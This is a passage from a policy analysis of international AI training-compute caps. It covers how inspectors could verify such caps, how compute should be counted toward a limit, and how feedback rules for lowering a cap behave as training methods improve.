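A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 11,700 chip-days, which a violator could divide in many ways. The last column of this table gives the views of Scher and colleagues on how hard it is to find clusters of each size:

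| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Easy |

MIRI's cap is hardest to verify for clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips. A cluster of that size can finish a forbidden training run in weeks or months, and a search for suspicious buildings may well miss it. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP within a year would take about 3,200 chips running continuously, which would be harder to hide.

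Electricity use doesn't help much in finding smaller secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and that about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would draw about 1.2 megawatts. The work that new chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centres.

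### Establishing what the chips compute

Training a model and running it use mostly the same basic arithmetic, so a single operation on a chip doesn't reveal which is happening. The crudest solution is to switch the chips off and verify that they have no power. MIRI's draft would require this wherever inspectors could not otherwise get enough assurance, but shutting the chips down would also end any useful work they were doing.

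A less drastic method restricts the links between chips. When many groups of chips train one model together, each group processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then have to share these adjustments, called gradients. For a model with 20 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of gradients is 40 gigabytes. An answer of 1,000 tokens to a user is a few kilobytes. Over a link of one gigabit per second, sending the gradients would take more than five minutes, while sending the answer would take much less than a thousandth of a second.

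Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. They think this might be one of the most effective methods if states needed verification soon. However, strict bandwidth limits could restrict permitted work, since they might allow text but not images or video.

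The method works much better for a high cap than for a low one. At the speeds assumed above, a single pod of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months and 10^26 FLOP in 25 years without exchanging anything with other pods. Smaller pods would help under MIRI's cap, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that serving users efficiently can take dozens or even the low hundreds of closely connected chips. A treaty with MIRI's numbers would need a further check on what happens inside each pod.

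Inspectors could, for example, measure a pod's power draw. Experiments have classified computing jobs from measurements of this kind. But a state could disguise training as ordinary service, though the training might then run 20% slower. The check would be stronger if inspectors first saw the code for a permitted job and recorded the job's normal measurements. They then wouldn't need to look at the code again unless the measurements changed.

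Inspectors can get more detailed evidence by re-running parts of the training. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings, random seed and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors pick some segments and repeat the calculation for each, starting from the copy saved just before it. If the result matches the next saved copy, they have good evidence that the segment took place as declared.

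Re-running a modest sample of a run's segments can be enough to catch a false one. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 20 of them false, and re-running a false segment always exposes it. Re-running 100 segments chosen at random would then have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false segment, using a tenth of the original compute.

The practical difficulty is finding a data centre that both countries would trust with their code and model parameters, which may be among their most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart think building one might take years of joint work, because neither side could assume that the other's hardware was free of hidden weaknesses.

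Secure hardware could reduce the need for such trust. One design puts a small, separate processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count operations, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple version, which only confirms a chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-enabled monitoring a low grade, which is a reason for caution about these estimates.

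Cryptographers are working on another method, the zero-knowledge proof, which would let an operator prove that a training run stayed below a cap without revealing the code or data. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* describes a design whose first use would be verifying compute thresholds, but lists thirteen open problems to solve before anyone could deploy it.

Complete systems are at a similar stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first high-level architecture so that readers can look for weaknesses before anyone tests it in a laboratory. A discussion of the same design on LessWrong, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*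 argues that such verification is possible, but describes a field that is still developing its building blocks and pilot systems. One goal it describes is to prove that a set of chips does only inference and no training, which is close to what a compute cap needs.

### Adding up the declared work

Inspectors will never be able to re-run everything, so an operator has to show that the compute left unverified is too little for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days available in 30 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 11,700 of them, or 3.9%, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the month's chip time to rule one out. A violator who spread the run over a year would need only 0.3% of the year's chip time.

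Idle chips alone could perform more computation than that margin. In the AI Futures Project's example of a company's compute use, 7% of the compute is idle. For this data centre, 7% of monthly capacity is 21,000 chip-days, enough for about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have to confirm that those chips were in fact idle. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the problem nearly disappears, because the whole data centre could perform only about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month.

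Chips also do more arithmetic than a run requires, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP may be innocent, but it is five times MIRI's cap, and an operator could use recomputation to explain away a hidden second run. Limits on the links between pods don't have this weakness, because they prevent pods from training together even when the records are incomplete.

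### What counts towards the total

Even with complete records, someone must decide which operations count toward a model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding this. They are meant to produce standards that are hard to game, that don't discourage developers from reducing risks, and that companies and jurisdictions can apply consistently. The first two aims can conflict. Counting every operation leaves fewer loopholes, but a developer close to the cap might then skip the training that teaches its model to refuse dangerous requests.

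One dispute is over how to count operations done at different numerical precisions. Suppose a run takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers. If a regulator converts them to 16-bit operations in proportion to the number of bits, the total is 7.5 × 10^23 and the run stays within a cap of 10^24. MIRI's draft uses the higher of the two figures, so the same run would be illegal.

Legal texts also differ in how they treat fine-tuning and synthetic data. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that President Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold, whereas the EU's AI Act counts both fine-tuning and synthetic data if they are "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment".

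The choice of what to count can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^23 on generating synthetic text and 10^23 on fine-tuning. The EU's method gives a total of 1.05 × 10^24, just over a cap of 10^24. MIRI's draft counts processes that change a model's parameters, which seems to leave out generating text, so its total would be 9 × 10^23, under the cap. The EU's wording is also harder to audit because it depends on what the developer intended. A company might generate text for customers and decide only later to train on it.

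A run that crashes or produces a useless model adds little to the final model's abilities, which is a reason to leave it out of that model's total, as Aguirre's rule does for discarded trials. But the operator still has to record it in the account of chip time. Otherwise they could call a forbidden run a failure and secretly keep the model.

When a developer reuses an older model, the inspector has to establish where the new run started. Re-running could help, because training from scratch begins with random numbers that the declared seed should reproduce. If the starting parameters match neither those numbers nor a registered model, the developer needs to explain where they came from. Distillation is harder to detect this way, because the student model can start from random numbers and still learn from the teacher's answers.

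Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. If two data centres each use 6 × 10^23 FLOP on the same model, they exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP together, although neither site's records show a violation. Inspectors therefore have to add up the compute used on each model across all sites, and inspectors in different countries have to compare their records. MIRI's draft treats chips as one cluster if they work on a job together, even if they are in different buildings.

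### Audited disclosure of compute use

Companies could begin some of this accounting without a treaty. The AI Futures Project's cap on capabilities research relies on audited breakdowns of compute use, which it calls Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job, with details that depend on the type of job, such as the user, the time, the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

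Checking what chips are used for is much harder than counting them. Two inspectors who count the chips in a room should get the same answer. To tell whether an hour on one of those chips went to research or to customer service, they would need to know who asked for the work and what happened to the result.

A model might write a program for a customer, write one for the company's own researchers, take a safety test, or attempt a task as part of reinforcement learning. The chips are running a model in each case, so a power meter or network monitor might show little difference between these uses. The right category for a computation can also change after the audit. If a company answers a customer in January and trains on the conversation in June, some of the computation it counted as customer service in January turns out to have been capabilities work.

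An auditor would therefore need to trace a sample of jobs from the request to the eventual use of the output. That requires access to the company's users, transcripts and training data, all of which are sensitive. A reliable chip count still helps, because it sets the total that the categories must add up to.

How much misclassification matters depends on the limit. The scheme's designers expect a 6% error. If that is a share of total compute, a company with a 15% research cap would still use far less for research than the 66% in their example. But in the data centre with 10,000 H100s, 6% of one month's chip time would be enough for a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Disclosure with this much error could support a slowdown but not a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

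Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every way of slowing AI would benefit from such disclosures, since without them a company could follow a rule on some of its compute and hide the rest. They also hope companies will adopt the scheme voluntarily. Competitors could then trust a company that said it was slowing down, and legislators who later wanted a binding limit would have a tested system to build on.

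### Undeclared chips and distributed training

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they cover only the chips inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. If the world had two million chips as fast as an H100 and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, 20,000 would be missing. A single owner could use those to perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

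The main concern is that a state could gather a large number of chips in secret, since chips scattered among thousands of small owners would be much less dangerous. MIRI proposes combining chip tracking with evidence from people, because a secret project needs experts, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Its draft protects and rewards whistleblowers and allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart also consider interviews and whistleblower programmes ready to use and likely to be effective, though neither method could guarantee that a determined state had hidden nothing.

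Distributed training makes the search harder because it lets a violator use many small sites instead of one large one. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, though over its own fast network. Researchers have also reduced how often distant sites need to exchange gradients, though mostly in smaller experiments. Scher and Thiergart consider a run divided among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and note that a state determined to cheat could easily afford it even if the division made the run 30% more expensive.

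One response is to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, which is why MIRI's limit is only 16 H100s. Its draft would also restrict research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities. The drawbacks are that more owners would have to admit inspectors and some computer scientists would have to stop their work. If methods improved enough for ordinary gaming computers to contribute, inspectors would have to either ignore those computers or intrude on private homes.

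Imperfect verification can still be useful. Scher and Thiergart aim to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. They think states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, if those states were willing to admit inspectors where the technology wasn't ready. But they expect a limit on large training runs to be difficult to verify.

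Their standard is high because they assume governments might spend billions of dollars on deception. A national regulator checking whether companies follow domestic law has an easier task. Companies have fewer ways to hide a violation than states do, are generally more law-abiding, and are likely to have employees who would report a violation.

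## Adjusting the limit over time, and whether adjustment converges

Even if every training run stays below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the best model a developer can train within that limit improves every year. Safeguards may also improve, which could justify a higher limit. Most proposals therefore let someone revise the limit, but they differ on when and in which direction.

### Rules for changing the limit

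Two of the treaty proposals would lower the cap as methods improve. Hausenloy and colleagues want their consortium to lower its threshold over time, though they concede that a compute threshold may stop working once strong models are small and cheap to build. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more definite trigger. Their expert panel would lower the cap when a model matches its predecessors with less compute. They don't say by how much, but the obvious choice is to cut the cap by the same factor, so if a new model matched last year's with a quarter of the compute, the cap would fall to a quarter of its previous level.

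A trigger can instead be set relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared this approach with fixed thresholds by forecasting how many models each would cover. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes by extrapolating from how it was divided between 2017 and 2023.

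In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). A trigger covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch 14 to 16 new models a year. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the data include only notable models.

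A relative trigger keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it rises with every record run, so it can't hold capability at any particular level. If a cap instead limited every new run to a tenth of the largest so far, no run could set a record, and the cap would stay at a tenth of the largest run at the time the rule began.

Other rules, such as OpenAI's monitoring milestone, raise the limit once developers or governments have shown that they can handle more capable systems. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what conditions states should attach to a compute limit like MIRI's. Earlier proposals had mostly left these conditions vague. Finke looked at eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none lists criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties deal mainly with states that want to leave before the goal is reached.

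Finke grades the possible conditions on four properties. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, and verifiability is how clearly states can tell that it has been met. The others are how much freedom the condition leaves each state and whether it has worked in earlier treaties:

| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
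|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the limit is permanent) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal in exceptional circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

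Finke gives accuracy the most weight, and only progress in preparedness scores high on it, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress. One possible measure is how well a model withstands paid testers who try to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that no paid tester defeated on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of attempts. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty body that had raised the limit after the first result would have acted too early.

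Incident counts have different weaknesses. Someone who wanted to keep the limit in place could cause incidents deliberately, and a period with few incidents under the limit is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions. If the states could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The notice period is meant to give signatories enough time to stay ahead if an outsider starts to catch up.

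MIRI's draft is much harder to leave than Finke's version. Scher and colleagues give it unlimited duration and expect a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. A state that left would still be subject to the draft's "protective actions" if credible evidence showed that it was trying to develop superintelligence. Finke's version would probably attract more signatories, but its default is risky because the limit would expire after five to seven years if the states never agreed on conditions, and training methods would by then be far better than at the start.

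### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

If methods improve by a factor of g every year, then after t years the same training compute is worth g^t times as much effective compute. To keep effective compute at its original level, the authority has to set the cap at

C₀ / g^t,

where C₀ is the original cap. So a cap that holds capability constant must itself fall by a factor of g every year. If the authority leaves the cap alone, effective compute grows by g a year and uses up a safety margin of M after ln M / ln g years.

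Published estimates of g differ enormously, and so does the time that a hundredfold margin would last:

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time to use up a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 4.2 years |
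| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many benchmarks | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted mean | The same | 60× | 1.1 years |

MIRI's draft sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP and begins monitoring at 10^22, which is also a hundredfold margin. If the technical body kept lowering the cap to hold capability constant, the cap would reach the monitoring level after the times in the last column. Soon afterwards it would fall below the smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect.

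If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap would let effective compute grow by a factor of 3^5, or 243, over the five-year first phase of Finke's agreement. An authority that wanted effective compute to only double each year would have to cut the cap by a third annually. The treaty's FLOP limit would then fall each year, but the capability it allowed would still gradually rise.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more developers afford 10^24 FLOP, though it doesn't change what they can do with it. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year and that methods improve about threefold a year. Together these divide the cost of reaching a given capability by 3.9 each year. MIRI estimates that a training run at its cap costs a million dollars. At these rates, training an equally capable model four years later would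 cost about $4,300. Inspectors would have to monitor more and more chips to catch everyone who could train one.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, which is that a fixed budget buys a better model. Without a cap, the biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous ability first, and governments then have some time to prepare before others can afford it. A cap could shorten that time, because once hundreds of developers can pay for a training run at the cap, any of them might be the first to reach a dangerous ability that new methods have made possible, and the rest could follow almost immediately.

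### Why the estimates differ

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024, is the source of the threefold yearly rate that most of the treaty literature uses. It fits a scaling law in which effective model size and effective data grow exponentially over time, and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The method assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer worked on the estimate, acknowledges that correcting this could make the estimated rate much higher or lower.

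Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more directly, by combining results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score per model. To separate the effect of methods from that of compute, they estimated how much the score rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average across families gives sixfold progress in methods a year, but Llama 2 alone gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimate ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

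Their scores can also be used to estimate how much progress would continue under a fixed compute cap. The score rises by about 0.3 points a year at constant compute, while the best models have improved by 0.55 points a year, so about 54% of the progress would continue. Ivanov's estimate for a limit on loss was almost the same, at 52%. At 0.3 points a year, better methods alone would close the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in about three and a half years. The 0.3 figure is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

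The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of 13 levels on a widely used index of model quality, the paper identifies models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model that reached it, and fits a line through them where there are at least two. The slopes range from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold, and some rest on only two models. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and got a weighted mean of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects about twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

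These numbers are so high partly because they measure how quickly others can catch up to a level that some model has already reached. Followers know the level is possible, can often copy the method, and can train on the leading model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. The MIRI estimate also includes gains from post-training, which the older studies mostly leave out. Some of the apparent progress may not be real, because newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind.

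Officials should choose a rate that fits the purpose of the cap. If they want to keep everyone below an ability that an existing model has, they need a catch-up rate. If they want to prevent something that nobody has built, such as superintelligence, there is no model to copy, so they need the rate of progress at the frontier, which is probably slower. An accounting rule like Aguirre's, which counts a teacher model's compute towards its student's total, would remove much of what distillation adds to the catch-up rate.

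Another reason for the disagreement is that some gains appear only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the main kind of language network before 2017, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI puts it at 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

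On this account, much of the measured progress came from developers using more compute, which let them benefit more from methods they already had. For small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only twentyfold in ten years, or by a factor of 1.35 a year. The weak point is that the account extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

If gains grow with scale, dividing the cap by g overcorrects. Suppose a new method multiplies the effect of compute by ten at 10^24 FLOP but only by three at 10^23. An authority that saw the tenfold gain would cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A developer using the new method at that cap would match only what the old method achieves with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the intended 10^24.

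Better training data probably explains much of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) finds that most of the gain in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2024 came from better data collection and filtering. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little, because its main contribution may have been something other than saving compute. Progress from data is awkward for an authority that adjusts a cap, because anyone who obtains a better dataset gets the gain at once.

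Epoch AI's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A hundredfold margin would last more than six and a half years at twofold a year and about 14 months at fiftyfold. An authority that can't determine the rate in advance will have to set a cap, observe what developers achieve under it, and adjust the cap.

### Correcting the limit by feedback

A simple model shows what repeated correction can achieve. It is an illustration, with invented rules for the reviews.

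Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the effective compute that the cap allows and the amount the authority intends. If x is 0 the cap is right, and if x is 1 it allows ten times too much. At each review the authority measures x and lowers the cap by kx on the same scale, or raises it if x is negative. The gain k is the share of the error that it corrects. With k = 1 it corrects a ninefold error completely, and with k = 0.5 it cuts the cap by a factor of three. Before the next review, better methods add a drift d, which for yearly reviews is log₁₀ g. Therefore

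next x = (1 − k)x + d.

The error x stops changing when it equals d/k. Each review multiplies the error's distance from d/k by 1 − k, so the error settles there if k is between 0 and 2. If k is between 1 and 2, the error alternates between values above and below d/k as it approaches it, and if k is above 2, these swings keep growing.

Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the cap is exactly right at the start. The table gives the ratio of allowed to intended effective compute just before each yearly review:

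| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | Any of these, with an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Long run | 9 | 3 | 2.1 | 1 |

So the adjustment converges, but to a level above the target, where the yearly cut, kx, equals the drift. The cap then falls threefold a year, as it should, but stays too high, because the authority makes cuts only in response to an error. More frequent reviews reduce the error. With two reviews a year and k = 0.5, the cap would settle at three times the intended level instead of nine.

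To remove the offset, the authority has to account for progress before it happens. If it lowers the cap by kx + f at each review, where f is its forecast of the drift, the error settles at (d − f)/k, which is zero when the forecast is right. The last column of the table shows this case.

A wrong forecast also leaves an offset. If officials expect threefold progress and get sixteenfold, then with k = 0.5 the cap settles at (16/3)^2, or about 28 times the intended level, compared with 256 times without any forecast. If they expect sixteenfold progress and get threefold, the cap settles at about 1/28 of the intended level.

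The authority can use its own records to improve the forecast. If it has cut the cap threefold every year and tests still find the same ninefold error, methods must be improving threefold a year. It can add that amount to its future cuts, and the error will shrink towards zero.

### Noisy tests and late reviews

The model assumes that the authority can measure x, but in practice it would have to infer effective compute from capability tests, which are imprecise. A stronger correction leaves a smaller offset but passes more of the measurement error on to the cap. If each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation s, the resulting error in the cap has a standard deviation of s × √(k / (2 − k)). If a typical measurement is wrong by a factor of three, the cap typically varies around its resting point by a factor of 1.9 when k = 0.5 and by a factor of 6.7 when k = 1.5.

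Ho and colleagues tested how well their combined score detects changes in the speed of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, they could detect a doubling within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation, not as proof of an acceleration. The real data show an acceleration of 1.95 times from April 2024, just under their twofold threshold for declaring one.

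An authority that used this method to adjust a cap would therefore tighten it fairly often for no reason. Developers harmed by those mistakes would have good grounds to dispute later measurements, even correct ones.

Delay is more damaging than noise. Suppose each correction uses the previous review's measurement, because testing and negotiation take a year. Then next x = x − k × (previous x) + d, and the error settles only if k is below 1. Setting k = 1 corrected a known error perfectly in the simpler model, but here it makes the cap swing back and forth forever. With k = 0.5 and threefold progress, the cap still settles at nine times the intended level, but first climbs to almost 16 times.

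Since k has to stay below 1, a delayed authority without a forecast will always settle more than one year's progress above its target. A good forecast matters more when the delay is longer.

The authority could schedule reviews by growth in effective compute instead of by date, for example by retesting after every fourfold increase. The drift between reviews would then stay the same however fast the field moved. With training compute held at the cap, a retest would be due every 15 months if the efficiency of methods grew threefold a year, every six months if it grew sixteenfold, and every four months if it grew sixtyfold. But to know when a retest was due, the authority would have to track the efficiency of current methods, which would require frequent, cheaper measurements between the thorough ones.

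### Sudden abilities and lasting overshoot

A steady offset is harmless if the authority aims far enough below the danger point. Suppose it aims for a tenth of the effective compute at which it thinks a dangerous ability appears. With yearly reviews, k = 0.5 and threefold progress, the cap settles at nine times the intended level, just inside the tenfold margin. With sixfold progress, it would settle at 36 times the intended level, well past the danger point. Without a forecast, the margin has to be larger than g^(1/k).

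The authority also can't count on a warning as the limit approaches the danger point, because abilities may appear abruptly. Models might fail a test of carrying out a complete cyberattack for several years, then pass it at the next review. The authority would have no error to correct until models already had the ability.

Progress in methods can also come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models also cost much more to run. With threefold progress between reviews and k = 0.5, each review cuts what a settled cap allows from nine times the intended level to three times. If a tenfold jump came just after a review, the cap would immediately allow 30 times the intended level, and 90 times by the next review. That review would remove only part of the excess.

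A new method can also improve existing models. Lowering the cap on training restricts only future runs, so the owner of a model trained under last year's higher cap can still improve it with this year's post-training. At threefold progress a year, a tenfold gain from post-training equals about two years of ordinary improvement. MIRI's separate limit on further training is meant to prevent such gains, but it doesn't cover better instructions or tools, which leave the parameters unchanged.

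In the feedback model, an error in one direction can cancel an earlier one in the other, but trained models persist. If the cap is ten times too high this year and ten times too low next year, the average error is zero, even though the models trained in the first year still exist. Safety therefore depends on the highest level anyone has ever reached under the cap.

Random errors therefore accumulate. Suppose k = 1, methods improve threefold a year, and measurements are typically wrong by a factor of three. Just before a review, the cap is on average three times the intended level. Over ten reviews, though, its highest point will typically be about 16 times the intended level. Later reviews can lower the cap, but they can't recall models that developers have already released.

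How permanent an overshoot is depends on who holds the model's parameters. Pilz and colleagues note that a company that offers a model only through its own service can continue to moderate how people use it. Once the company publishes the parameters, the model's spread is irreversible. An authority could reduce the damage from its mistakes by requiring developers to keep the parameters of new models private and secure until at least one further review. This would give the authority time to find an overshoot while a single company still controlled the model, though someone could still steal the parameters.

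Irreversibility is also a reason to start the cap below the intended level and raise it in small steps. Each increase can then overshoot by no more than the size of the step plus any capability gained from better methods in the meantime. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a similarly gradual approach for their consortium. However, people would go without the benefits of models that would have been harmless, possibly for years.

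### Does the cap slow the progress it has to keep up with?

So far the drift has been independent of the cap. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow them down, and then the cap would not have to fall as quickly.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in each innovation's original publication and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many innovations would have fit under caps of different sizes. Even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 chips.

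The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which is 1/250 of the level at which monitoring of a single run would start under MIRI's draft. The transformer's inventors trained each model on one machine with eight chips of the time. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a model. Some of these nine did need many chips for a short time.

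The caps in Barnett's study are also stricter than most proposed ones. They cover everything a researcher computes in a given period, whereas a limit on each training run would allow any number of small experiments. A per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped very little of this research, which is why MIRI wants to ban it separately.

The study could be wrong in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and later tests of whether a method still helps in large models. It also leaves out post-training and whatever companies have kept secret. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that need little compute to test.

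The compute used to develop new methods has been rising, growing about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. Barnett extrapolates this trend to a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028, so caps at those levels might slow research by then. But the trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had available rather than how much they needed.

Excluding half of the innovations would not necessarily halve the rate of progress. If all of them contributed equally, progress would slow from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold (√3), and a hundredfold margin would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which would have fit easily under either of Barnett's caps.

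Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in methods. If the best methods show their full value only at large scale, researchers under a cap would benefit less from them and might not recognise them. The transformer is an imperfect example of a method that might have gone unrecognised, since it was already several times more efficient than an LSTM in very small experiments. Their argument is stronger for the gains developers would have made by scaling up known methods, because a fixed cap would end those gains. Progress under such a cap could therefore be well below the historical rate.

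AI systems that do research could instead make the drift increase from one review to the next. Scher and Thiergart note that improving training methods is mostly intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early. If the drift keeps increasing, the feedback rule will no longer converge. Suppose methods improve threefold in the first year, sixfold in the second, twelvefold in the third and so on. With k = 0.5 and no forecast, the ratio of the cap to its correct level would eventually quadruple every year. A forecast that assumed a constant rate of progress would not prevent this, because the authority would also have to predict the acceleration.

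It is not known whether automated research would accelerate in this way. Epoch AI reports that estimates of the key quantity, how much extra progress each increase in research effort brings, fall both above and below the level needed for acceleration. It adds that methods whose benefits depend on scale could slow progress, since AI researchers would need ever larger training runs to use them. A cap that kept AI systems too weak to do such research would also prevent the acceleration, unless a developer had already built a system that could do it.

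## Capabilities that a single limit does not track

A model has many capabilities, and each depends on more than the quantity a cap limits, but a rule that raises or lowers the cap in response to tests treats capability as one number. Two developers who stay within a limit of 10^25 FLOP can build models with very different abilities, and one model may be dangerous even if the other is not.

### One capped input among several

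How well an AI system carries out a cyberattack depends on the compute spent on pre-training (P), on post-training (R) and on running the model during the attack (I). It also depends on the quality of the training data (D), the tools the system can use (T) and the number of copies its owner runs (N). Therefore

capability = f(P, R, I, D, T, N),

with a different function f for each capability. If a law caps only P, the highest capability anyone can reach is the value of f when a developer pushes the other five inputs as far as possible. The cap keeps that value below the danger point only if something else bounds the other inputs, such as cost or another law, or if their effect levels off.

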